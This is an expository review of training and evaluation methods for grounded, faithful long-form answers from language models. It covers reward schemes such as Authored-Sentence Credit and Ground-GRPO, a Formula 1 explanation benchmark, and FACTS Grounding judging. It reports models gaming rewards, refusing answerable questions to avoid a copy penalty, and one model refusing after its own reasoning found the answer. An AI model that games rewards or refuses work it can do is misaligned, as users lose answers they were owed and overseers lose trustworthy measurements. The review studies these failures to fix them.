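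The other defence subtracts a penalty for copied text. The penalty's weight is *s*_c − *s*_a, measured on the training questions, so that a copied sentence would earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8%, but the model refused 64.5% of the questions. A refusal avoids the penalty because it contains no copied text, and the checker must have accepted most refusals as supported. If it had rejected them all, the average reward would have been at most 35.5, but it was 92.0. Many of these refusals were wrong. Across all models and question sets, a judge model found that the passages at least partly answered the question in 47.2% of refusals by models trained with the copy penalty.

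One test question is about the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. According to the passage, the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery but does tax winnings from elsewhere. The untrained Qwen3.5 4B wrote that California doesn't tax lottery winnings, which is too broad. After GRPO with either penalty, the model replied that the passages didn't contain the answer.

### One score for a whole answer

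GRPO also has trouble telling a copied sentence from a good authored one because it scores whole answers. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage, the number that determines how strongly training makes the word more or less likely:

*A* = (*R* − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all answers to the question. (The software adds a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.)

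Suppose one three-sentence answer has two well-supported authored sentences and one copied sentence, while another has two equally good authored sentences and one unsupported one. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3. The mean is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the two good sentences in the second answer less likely. The second answer would have earned the full reward if it had left out its unsupported sentence.

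Pham and colleagues calculated how often GRPO would reinforce each kind of sentence in their samples from the untrained models. Excluding sentences whose answers scored exactly average, it would have reinforced 72.0% of the copied sentences, 75.5% of the supported and informative authored ones, 58.8% of the empty ones, and 20.7% of the unsupported authored ones. The answer-level score therefore works against unsupported claims, but it barely favours supported, informative authored sentences over copied ones.

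*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem in small models that reason before they answer. When GRPO rewarded only the final answer, unfaithful steps became more common in the reasoning behind correct answers. The paper proposes scoring each step separately, but its experiments don't include long-form writing.

### Authored-Sentence Credit

The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), changes both the reward and the unit that GRPO compares. Each sentence has to pass three tests:

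- The copy test gives no credit if at least half of the words are in copied runs.
- The vacuity test gives the checker the question in place of the passages. If the checker still accepts the sentence, the sentence is empty and earns nothing.
- The support test gives the checker the passages. If it reports a probability of support *p* above 0.5, the credit is 1 − ln *p*/ln 0.5. Otherwise the credit is zero.

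Under the formula in the last test, credit rises with the checker's confidence. A sentence with *p* = 0.6 earns 0.26, one with *p* = 0.9 earns 0.85, and one with *p* = 1 earns 1.

ASC then compares each sentence with all the sentences in all eight answers to the question:

*a* = (*r* − μ)/σ

where *r* is the sentence's credit, and μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of the credits of all those sentences. In the two-answer example, if the checker is certain of the four good authored sentences, each of them earns 1. The copied and unsupported sentences earn 0. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation 0.47, so the four good sentences have an advantage of +0.71 and the other two −1.41. Training now makes the good sentences in both answers more likely. A sentence that fails any of the tests always has the lowest advantage in its group, so training never reinforces it.

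The method adds no additional model, and the only extra checking is one call per authored sentence for the vacuity test. Training a 9B model took about three and a half hours on eight H100 graphics cards, two of which ran the checker.

### Four models on five sets of questions

Pham and colleagues tested the models on new questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, and on ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA, which they had kept out of training. The error rate is the share of authored sentences that the passages don't support, as judged by Gemma 4 31B, a model from a different family than the checker. Each cell gives the average over the five datasets before and after training with ASC.

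| Model | Error rate (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Words per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.7 → 2.9 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28 → 22 | 97 → 109 | 4.9 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.0 → 5.4 | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30 → 24 | 104 → 111 | 5.3 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 → 10.9 | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38 → 25 | 50 → 55 | 4.7 → 0.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 → 16.1 | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40 → 25 | 53 → 56 | 4.3 → 2.5 |

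The error rate fell for every model on every set of questions, with a median reduction of 38% across the 20 combinations. The models also wrote a median of 46% more supported sentences of their own. In 16 of the 20 combinations, they wrote fewer unsupported sentences of their own per answer, so the error rate fell not only because they wrote more supported ones. The improvement was slightly larger on the three sets kept out of training (a median of 38%) than on the other two (32%).

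A simpler method, the "sentence reward", uses the same comparison between sentences as ASC but credits every supported sentence equally, without the copy and vacuity tests. Its average error rate was lower than ASC's on three of the four models, for example 14.7% compared with 16.1% on Llama 3.2 3B. Pham and colleagues exclude most of its results from the ranking because it took a "shortcut", which they define as raising copying, empty sentences or refusals by more than 3 points or cutting length by more than 15%. The sentence reward increased copying by a median of 3.8 points, only just over the limit. Under this rule, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations, but this would fall to 8 if the limit were 10 points instead of 3. The stronger argument for ASC is that its answers contain more of the model's own supported writing, about 1.6 sentences per answer on Llama 3.1 8B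 compared with 1.0 for the sentence reward.

Readers may not value the extra sentences much. Two judge models compared whole answers and rated ASC's about equal to those of the untrained models, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Two human annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred ASC's answer in 22, the untrained model's in 12 and neither in the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. ASC doesn't test whether a sentence is relevant. Its answer to the lottery question gets California's tax rule right and adds useful federal withholding rates, but then describes how winners can receive a jackpot in 30 annual payments.

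### How much of the improvement is real?

For each of 250 ELI5 questions, the annotators also labelled one random authored sentence from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which model had written which. The passages failed to support 33.2% of the untrained model's sentences and 24.8% of the ASC version's, a reduction of about a quarter. On the same set, the error rate measured by Gemma, the automatic judge, fell from 27.9% to 17.4%, or by 38%. The improvement is therefore real, but the automatic judge probably overstates it.

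The absolute error rates are much less certain, especially for the Qwen models. A sentence counts as an error only if Gemma, when asked whether the sentence is supported, gives "Yes" a probability below 0.00000000035. Pham and colleagues chose this threshold because it agreed best with human labels on half of the RAGTruth answers, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 81% on the other half. But it produces very low error rates for Qwen. On ELI5, Gemma rejected 6.0% of the untrained Qwen3.5 9B's authored sentences, while the original 770-million-parameter MiniCheck rejected 29.1%.

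This matters when comparing the untrained Qwen3.5 4B with Llama 3.1 8B after training with ASC, because their ranking depends on the checker. In the table, Qwen has the lower error rate, 7.0% against 10.9%, although it is half the size. On these figures, choosing a newer base model helps at least as much as choosing a better training method. The other two checkers that Pham and colleagues used, both small, give the opposite ranking. Averaged over the five sets, MiniCheck accepted 79.0% of Qwen's authored sentences and 85.5% of Llama's, while AlignScore accepted 89.7% and 91.3%.

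The base model clearly affects the result, but how much it matters compared with the training depends on the judge. The human labels can't resolve this, because the test on 250 questions included only Llama. The effect of ASC on a given model is better established, since results improved in all 20 combinations when measured with the small MiniCheck and in 19 when measured with AlignScore.

### Which tests matter

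Pham and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 9B with one part of ASC removed or changed at a time.

| Version | Mean error rate (%) | Error rate on ExpertQA (%) | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words (%) | Empty sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ASC | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 22.2 | 13.3 |
| No copy test | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| No vacuity test | 4.0 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
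| One advantage per answer | 4.0 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 25.1 | 18.3 |
| Same credit for all supported sentences | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 20.9 | 12.8 |

Without the copy test, copying rose above the untrained model's 28%, but the error rate was slightly lower than with full ASC. The copy test therefore makes the model write more sentences of its own without making them more reliable. Removing the vacuity test had the clearest effect on reliability, doubling the error rate on ExpertQA. Using a single advantage for a whole answer led to more supported sentences, but also more errors on four of the five sets.

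A model could pass the copy test by copying just under half of each sentence. In the ASC version of the models, 9.2% of authored sentences had a copied share between 40% and 50%, compared with 11.3% before training. The test only matches exact words, though, so a sentence that follows the source closely with a few synonyms still counts as authored.

### The case for copying

Copying works well when a reader mainly needs every sentence to be right. In RAGTruth's human labels, the error rate fell steadily as sentences contained more copied text, from 13.7% in the tenth with the least to 0.6% in the tenth with the most. A program can also confirm that a quotation matches its source without relying on a checker. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards are enough where people want verbatim quotation. But their own GRPO model is a poor example, because it quoted so little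 that it left out much of the answer.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, trained models to copy deliberately. They argue that rewording a source creates opportunities for error, and that copied text is its own evidence. They tried three ways of prompting a model to copy. In the first, the model selects sentences from the source passages and puts them in a sensible order. In the second, it adds linking sentences of up to 15 words. In the third, one model drafts an answer and another suggests revisions until enough of the text comes from the passages.

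The linking sentences were risky. A judge model compared answers for false connections, meaning conclusions that join unrelated parts of the passages. With Llama 3.1 8B on RAGTruth, answers with linking sentences rated 226 points lower than ordinary answers, which means they won about one comparison in five. A writer in PIC-Bench faces the same difficulty when a list of claims omits the connections between them. Reordered sentences without links also rated slightly below ordinary answers, even though they scored 18 points higher on MiniCheck. The revised drafts did better, with a 20-point rise in MiniCheck score and clearly fewer distorted facts according to the judge.

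Long and colleagues then used DPO to train three models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to prefer answers with a lot of copied text. They filtered the answers for support, relevance and fluency, so copying alone wasn't enough. The training used only 365 questions, with about five preference pairs from each, but the answers were written by DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

The main test was FaithEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions with passages that support a false answer. The trained Llama 3.1 8B chose the passage's answer 92.6% of the time, compared with 68.1% for the best other method and 47.5% for GPT-4o. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval, although Long and colleagues excluded these from the test. They also added the passage's answer to the preferred training texts and a wrong answer to some of the rejected ones. Without this step,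 accuracy on another set, ConFiQA, often fell close to the untrained model's. Removing the copied answers from the training data also lowered accuracy on ConFiQA, so copying contributed.

These results show that the models learned to rely on a passage over their memory, but they are weak evidence about long answers because the test accepts only a single letter. The models did learn to copy selectively when asked to reason in writing. The Llama 3 8B version took about 84% of its words from the passage, and its answers had a median length of 126 tokens. CoCoLex, a method that steers the model towards words in the source as it writes, took 99% of its words from the passage but mentioned the expected answer in only 17.9% of its FaithEval responses.

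Copying helps most when the passage directly states the answer. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, the trained Llama 3 8B scored 86.9% on questions where human experts had easily agreed on the answer, 11 points more than the untrained model scored when instructed to rely on the passage. Where the experts had first disagreed, the gain was only 2 points, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a small loss. Copying is therefore a sound choice for a help desk that quotes a manual or a tool that finds clauses in a contract, but it is much less suited to questions that require combining several documents. Long and colleagues also warn that a copying model repeats its sources' errors word for word, and that their method assumes the passages contain the answer.

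### When the passages hold no answer

ASC makes the same assumption. A refusal usually earns no credit, because the checker either rejects it or accepts it from the question alone. Training therefore makes refusals less likely even when they are right. For 85.4% of the untrained models' refusals, a judge model classified the passages as not containing the answer. ASC answered most of these questions anyway. Only 5.5% of the authored sentences in these answers were unsupported, so ASC mostly wrote supported sentences that didn't answer the question. The judge rated ASC's answer above the refusal in only 32.3% of comparisons.

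The untrained models already refused far too rarely. The judge found the answer in the passages for only 363 of the 1,183 ExpertQA questions, or 31%. The untrained Qwen3.5 9B refused 7.3% of the questions, and the ASC version refused 0.1%.

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to refuse as well as to answer and cite. Their method, Ground-GRPO, has two stages. The first uses 300 questions that are answerable from the documents. A statement that contains an expected answer earns 0.5. A correct citation adds another 0.5, and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of which are unanswerable from the documents. It keeps these rewards and adds 0.5 for attempting an answerable question and up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one with a standard phrase. Both stages also reward the correct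 output format.

They report a Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores for correct answers, appropriate refusals and accurate citations. The refusal score itself averages two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. If a share *p* of the questions is answerable, a model that answers everything has a refusal score of *p*/(1 + *p*). One such model had a refusal score of 23.9% on ExpertQA, which implies that about 31% of the questions were answerable in this test too. Sim and colleagues left ExpertQA out of training. The table gives results on it, all in percentages, for two models that reason before answering.

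| Model | Training | Questions answered | Refusal score | Citation score | Trust-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning version | None | 98.0 | 26.6 | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| | First stage only | 98.5 | 26.0 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| | Second stage only | 97.7 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 30.6 |
| | Both stages | 45.5 | 63.8 | 39.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | None | 82.6 | 43.7 | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| | First stage only | 99.4 | 25.9 | 50.8 | 37.8 |
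| | Second stage only | 80.8 | 45.6 | 49.0 | 44.5 |
| | Both stages | 52.7 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |

Neither stage alone taught the Llama model to refuse, but together they halved the share of questions it answered. Sim and colleagues suggest that learning to answer, cite and refuse at once makes the reward too noisy. The first stage adds only 10% more training questions, so the extra data is unlikely to explain the difference. Even after both stages, the two models answered considerably more than 31% of the questions.

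The method was much less reliable for models that answer without reasoning first. The ordinary Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered at most 4% of the questions in the three datasets used for training, which also include ASQA and ELI5, before it was trained, and all of them afterwards. The first stage probably taught it always to answer. GRPO learns only from differences between sampled answers, so the reward for refusing has no effect if none of the eight answers to an unanswerable question is a refusal. Gemma 2 9B also answered everything after training, but Qwen3 8B without reasoning learned to refuse well.

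The penalty for incorrect citations also affected refusals. Without it, Qwen3 8B answered nearly every question, and its refusal score on QAMPARI fell from 68.0% to 22.8%, the same score as a model that never refuses.

For most of the models without reasoning, SFT on answers written by GPT-4 worked better than Ground-GRPO alone. On ELI5, Llama 3.1 8B had a Trust-Score of 44.1% after SFT, compared with 24.4% after Ground-GRPO alone. Adding Ground-GRPO after SFT raised the average on ELI5 by about 4 points but lowered it by 7 to 10 points on QAMPARI, where the answers are lists. It could also make a model too cautious. After SFT, DPO and Ground-GRPO, Qwen3 4B had a Trust-Score of 56.0% on ExpertQA, 10.6 points higher than without Ground-GRPO, but it answered only 16.8% of the questions.

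A model can also refuse after finding the answer. When asked who has scored the most goals in world football, one model identified Josef Bican, with 805, in its reasoning but then replied that it couldn't find an answer. Sim and colleagues added a reward for agreement between the reasoning and the final reply. Agreement rose by 8% on average, while the Trust-Score fell by 1.2%.

Ground-GRPO doesn't replace ASC, because it rewards and penalizes only statements that contain an expected answer. Training doesn't penalize unsupported remarks elsewhere in the reply or discourage copying. Ground-GRPO also needs a list of expected answers and a label for whether the documents can answer each question, whereas ASC needs only questions and passages. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with training on refusals. One way would be to reward refusals on questions labeled unanswerable and keep the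 three sentence-level tests for the rest.

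## Explaining Formula 1 strategy: fine-tuned 1B to 7B models against frontier models

A score that counts only supported sentences favours short answers in testing as well as in training. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measures how much frontier models, the most capable general models of the time, leave out when they explain decisions in Formula 1 races. A 3-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached an F1 score of 98.2%, against 85.8% for the best frontier model. This is the largest lead a small model has over much larger ones in any of these experiments, but much of it probably comes from how the test was built.

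### Listing every fact that counts

Open questions have no complete list of facts to measure recall against. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead counts supported facts up to a fixed number. *Beyond Precision* (2026) takes its list from retrieved documents, which may lack some relevant facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues against fixed lists altogether. For example, two answers about which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient can name different dishes and be equally good.

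Race timing data makes the job much easier because it shows when each Formula 1 car stopped to change tyres, which type of tyre (or "compound") it used and where it finished. In an "undercut", a driver stops before a rival to gain time on fresh tyres. In an "overcut", the driver stops later than the rival. For a question about an undercut, Santillana's list contains the lap on which each of the two drivers stopped, the move, its outcome and the time gained. For a question about one driver's tyre strategy, it contains the number of stops, the lap of each, the changes of compound and the finishing position.

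Santillana presents this completeness as something open-domain benchmarks lack, but He and colleagues had built it into PIC-Bench a year earlier. The important difference is that Santillana's standard prompt asks only for an explanation based on the data, not for every fact, so the model has to guess which facts will count. This is close to scoring a partial task by the rules of a full one. Tyre age, for example, isn't on the list, though someone who asks why an undercut worked might well want to hear about the rival's worn tyres.

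### The data and the checker

The benchmark has 7,253 instances from 150 races between 2018 and 2025, excluding 2022, when timing data was unavailable. Each instance combines race data with a question in English, Spanish or Portuguese. The 6,004 instances from 2018 to 2024 are for training and the 1,249 from 2025 are for testing. Splitting by season keeps the test races out of the training data, but both sets have the same types of question. To save money, Santillana compared the models on a sample of 207 test instances, mainly about tyre strategy, undercuts and overcuts.

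A GPT-5-family model extracts claims of fixed types from each answer, such as a pit lap, a change of compound or a finishing position. A program then compares each claim with the data and labels it supported, contradicted or unverifiable. This comparison is more dependable than asking a model whether a passage supports a sentence, so errors are more likely to come from the extraction. When Santillana repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V3.2, the ranking of the models did not change. The results correlated only moderately (0.55) with GPT-5.5's judgments of 120 whole explanations, and no human judged the answers.

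Claims outside the fixed types never reach the program. In one case, the data named two drivers and recorded only that one of them was protecting a teammate. A model said the teammate was Verstappen and that the move mattered for the championship. Neither detail was in the data, but the answer got a perfect precision score.

Another answer, from GPT-5.4 mini, said that Verstappen stopped on lap 12 and Russell on lap 13, but also that Russell stopped first. The program confirmed both laps and flagged the claim that Verstappen's overcut had failed, but it didn't check the order of stops because that isn't one of its claim types. The benchmark's own label also looks wrong, unless the question was about a later pair of stops, because a driver who stops first is attempting an undercut.

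### English results

| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 99.5 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 5.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 87.8 | 83.8 | 85.8 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8 | 76.3 | 79.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 82.5 | 66.6 | 73.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 52.8 | 65.4 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 46.9 | 59.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 82.0 | 42.0 | 55.5 | 5.0 |

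Santillana fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA on explanations of earlier races. The frontier models, all since superseded, had no training for the task and no examples in their prompts. The comparison is also uneven because a content filter on the hosting platform blocked 71 of the 207 English inputs for grok-4.3 and DeepSeek, so their scores cover only the other 136.

Even before fine-tuning, the 3B Qwen beat GPT-5.5 by 8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 14. This is probably because it tended to go through the data item by item, which this measure rewards, rather than because it explains race strategy better than GPT-5.5.

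The averages also suggest that GPT-5.5 lost points mainly because it included different facts. The fine-tuned Qwen made about 5.6 supported claims per answer and covered 96.8% of the list, so the average list probably has no more than about six facts. GPT-5.5 made about 5.1 supported claims but covered only 52.8% of the list, or roughly three facts. Its other two claims were presumably repetitions or correct statements that weren't on the list. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each claim covers at most one listed fact, but it makes the gap look much less like a difference in grounding.

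### When the most precise model isn't the best

Santillana's main argument is that ranking by precision rewards models for leaving things out. In the abstract's example, grok-4.3 had the highest precision in Portuguese (88.7%) but came last on F1 because its recall was only 46.2%.

This example is weaker than it sounds. GPT-5.5's precision in Portuguese was 88.6%, and all five models had F1 scores between 60.8% and 64.8%. In English and Spanish, grok-4.3 came first on both precision and F1. DeepSeek's Spanish results are a better example. It had the lowest precision of the five, 84.1%, but its recall of 71.9% put it second on F1, and the filter blocked only three of its inputs.

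The effect also appeared in a second test, in which the same models wrote weather forecasts from 150 records per language. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had 97.5% precision and covered 50.3% of the facts, while GPT-5.4 mini had 94.7% precision and covered 66.7%. Open-ended race summaries had the opposite problem, and DeepSeek's contained many statements that couldn't be confirmed from the data. Its summaries had 49% precision and 42% recall.

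Some of the low recall may come from the scoring. Grok-4.3's recall on the race questions fell from 83.8% in English to 71.0% in Spanish and 46.2% in Portuguese, while its precision hardly changed. The number of claims per answer also fell, from 8.9 to 6.8 to 4.3. DeepSeek's weather forecasts show a similar pattern. Shorter answers could explain this, but so could failed extractions, which leave an answer with no claims. Santillana warns that such failures reversed a ranking in earlier runs until the answers were rescored.

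The precision ranking is not entirely stable either. In a separate comparison of extraction methods, Gemini's English precision is 90.1% instead of 82.4%, enough to move it from third place to first.

### Asking for everything

Santillana tested whether the models had left facts out because they weren't asked for them. The new prompt was to include every fact the data supported, and it listed the kinds that counted, such as pit laps, compounds and time gained. With this prompt, mean recall in English fell from 60% to 47%. Only Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini improved, by 9 and 10 points, and grok-4.3 dropped from 84% to 27%.

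Santillana concludes that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage. However, it is very strange for a model to state 84% of the facts unprompted but only 27% when asked for all of them. The paper attributes the result to extra words that added no key facts and made the answers less precise, but precision rose for four models and stayed the same for grok-4.3. Higher precision with lower recall suggests that the extractor found fewer claims, either because the answers were shorter or because some extractions failed. Without the number of claims per answer, this test can't show whether the prompt caused the low coverage.

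GPT-5.4 mini did improve with more specific help. When Santillana showed it which of its claims were contradicted and which listed facts it had missed, then asked it to revise, its precision rose from 64.0% to 88.1% on a simpler, pattern-based scorer.

### Learning the template

Santillana concedes the main objection to the small model's win, which is that a program wrote its training answers by filling templates with the facts on the list. The model learned to state those facts in that form, and doing so raised its test score. The program itself had a precision of 100% on the 207 test instances, so for these questions the fine-tuned model adds little to what the program already does faster and without errors.

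Templates have long done well on this kind of measure. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), a simple template for basketball reports scored well on facts but very poorly on similarity to human writing. *Data-to-text Generation with Entity Modeling* (2019) again found that a template system beat neural models on factual precision and on coverage of the facts in human reports, for both basketball and baseball.

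*Pitwall* (Santillana, 2026), a later paper about a system that writes short briefings during live races, gives some idea of what happens when small models move away from templates. It trains one version of Qwen2.5 3B on template texts and another on 3,045 richer texts, 82% of them written by GPT-4o and the rest by the template. The template version stayed faithful in every test, but its outputs were only 28 to 52 tokens long. The richer version was livelier and still accurate when the data covered six cars, but it invented pursuing drivers, gaps and tyres when the data covered only the leader.

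Three other models trained on the richer texts behaved as follows when the data was sparse:

| Model | Parameters | Behaviour with sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Invented a driver who doesn't exist in Formula 1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | Used vague phrases, such as "the rest of the field chasing hard" |
| Mistral Instruct | 7B | Invented the presence of real drivers, more fluently than the others |

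Mistral had fitted the training texts best, so a good fit did not prevent unsupported claims. *Pitwall* attributes Phi-4-mini's restraint to better instruction-following, but this is a guess based on one model out of four, and the paper did not separately measure how well each model follows instructions. The training texts may also have contributed to the unsupported claims. The filter rejected GPT-4o's texts only if they contradicted the data or contained nothing checkable, so claims that the data neither confirmed nor contradicted could get through. Phi-4-mini remained accurate when compressed to 8 bits per parameter, but 4-bit compression introduced mistakes about tyres.

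### Outside the training data

*Pitwall*'s audit was small and included no error rates. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale with Qwen3 1.7B in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*. They fine-tuned the model on WebNLG, about 40,000 small sets of facts with matching human-written texts, then tested it on five other kinds of data. The table gives the average number of errors per text, as judged by GPT-5.1.

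| Data | Qwen3 1.7B, untrained | Trained on WebNLG | Trained on similar data | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey games | 1.38 | 1.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Weather | 6.10 | 16.66 | 4.47 | 0.76 |
| Phone specifications | 1.22 | 2.16 | 0.87 | 1.05 |
| Chart data | 2.11 | 2.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

Training on WebNLG improved the model only on the Wikidata facts, which look most like WebNLG. It made the model worse on all the other data, and nearly tripled the errors on the weather data. A fine-tuned model's success on one kind of data is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

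The small model can do much better with suitable training (fourth column). For each kind of data, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent took 100 real inputs, made many variants by removing or altering parts, and had a fine-tuned 32B model write the texts. After training on these, the 1.7B model made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on everything except weather. It also covered more of the content than the untrained version, so it hadn't just learned to write less. It is therefore plausible that some of the small model's advantage in the Formula 1 test is real, although GPT-4.1 had no examples to follow here either.

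### A fairer comparison

A fair test would give every model the same inputs and either tell each one which facts to cover or show the larger models a few finished answers. It would use training answers written by people rather than generated from a template, include questions in unfamiliar forms, and have people check a sample of the results.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this. It also used WebNLG, where the text should express every supplied fact. It compared larger models, which saw three examples similar to each test item, with two fine-tuned models: the older T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, and T5Gemma 2, which combines two 4B parts. According to one judge model, 17.5% of T5-large's texts and 23.2% of T5Gemma 2's had a faithfulness error, compared with 4.5% to 9.7% for the larger models. The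 larger models also left out fewer facts. But neither fine-tuned model is of the type that Santillana trained, so a modern small model might do better.

The human check showed a smaller gap. Among 110 texts from each model, the annotators found faithfulness errors in 14 from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550B model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The kinds of error differed more. T5-large mostly garbled names or got relations wrong, while all of Nemotron's errors were plausible additions. The judge models caught only one of the twelve additions in the two sets, so they overstated the larger model's lead. T5-large was more clearly worse on omissions, leaving out at least one fact in 11 texts, compared with one for Nemotron.

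Length matters too. WebNLG items have at most seven facts, and the fine-tuned Qwen's explanations contain between five and six claims, far fewer than the 50 or so in a PIC-Bench biography. If Qwen's rates stayed the same and errors were independent, about 78% of 50-claim answers would contain no unsupported claims, but only about 20% of answers given 50 facts would cover them all. The rates would probably get worse with length, since 9% of T5Gemma 2's texts had a faithfulness error when it was given one or two facts, and 38% did when it was given four or more.

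## FACTS Grounding: small models on the whole benchmark and on parts of it

FACTS Grounding tests long answers about whole documents instead of short lists of facts. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark with a public leaderboard on Kaggle. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 examples. Each combines a document from the web, a request and an instruction that usually tells the model to use only the document. In one example, a visitor to New York asks how window-washing robots work and what they mean for current window washers. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and cover fields such as finance, retail, medicine and law. The people who wrote the requests avoided creative writing, mathematics and anything that needs expert knowledge, so a bad answer is more likely to reflect poor grounding than poor reasoning.

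Google DeepMind released 860 of the examples and kept the other 859 private, so that developers can't train their models on the whole test. Models may have seen the documents during pretraining, but the requests were new.

### How the judges score an answer

Judge models first check whether an answer meets the request. This check rejects answers that are grounded but useless, such as saying only that a company "faced challenges in Q3" when the user asked why its revenue fell that quarter. The judges then check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. If one of these claims is unsupported, the whole answer counts as inaccurate.

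The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final score is the average of the percentages of answers that each judge rated accurate. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, here by about 3% on average.

The benchmark disqualified an answer for not meeting the request only if all three judges rejected it. This filter lowered scores by just 1% to 5%, and it probably misses most unhelpful answers. In a test on 450 labelled answers, GPT-4o, one of the judges, seems to have caught only 19% of those that didn't meet the request. Since all three judges have to agree, the filter can't have caught more than that.

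The judges' accuracy on grounding depended heavily on the prompt. When Jacovi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o for one verdict on a whole answer, it accepted 94% of the answers that people had labelled ungrounded. When the prompt required a label for every sentence first, GPT-4o accepted 32%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 95% to 56% with the same change. The benchmark uses the sentence-by-sentence prompt for both models, but an answer still fails if even one sentence is ungrounded.

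### New judges and lower scores

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* added three tests to the grounding test, covering answers from memory, answers from web searches and questions about images. The "FACTS Score" averages all four tests, so it is a poor guide to grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score, 68.8%, but came fourth on grounding.

The grounding examples stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 replaced the three original judges and used a revised prompt. The table gives some of the grounding scores from *The FACTS Leaderboard*, most with a margin of error of about two points.

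| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 |

Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5. GPT-4.1 did poorly here, although it beat much newer models on the summary leaderboard that Hobbs and Hinson cite. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third. Any preference a judge has for its own answers now affects half of its score instead of a third, so the judges' exact ranks aren't very informative.

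The new scores are also much lower than the old ones. In the developers' own figures, which LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page collects, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.3%. Stricter judging can explain most of the drop. Google DeepMind tested old and new judges on the same 320 labelled answers, and the precision and recall it reports imply these average rates:

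| Judges | Grounded answers accepted (%) | Ungrounded answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three original judges | 88.6 | 76.0 |
| Two new judges | 78.0 | 41.9 |

A model with 90% of its answers grounded would score about 87% with the original judges (0.9 × 88.6 + 0.1 × 76.0) and about 74% with the new ones. These figures are very close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's actual scores.

At the same rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only 78% with the new judges, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contain unsupported claims. But the rates can't be the same for every model, because a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%, and o4-mini scored 29.3%. The judges may find o4-mini's errors easier to spot, or many of its answers may not have met the request.

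### Small general models by size

The v2 table includes only proprietary models. The best source of scores for small models is Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers two generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The report's scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro exactly match those of Jacovi and colleagues, so the Gemma scores almost certainly come from the original judges too. The last column shows results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answer from memory.

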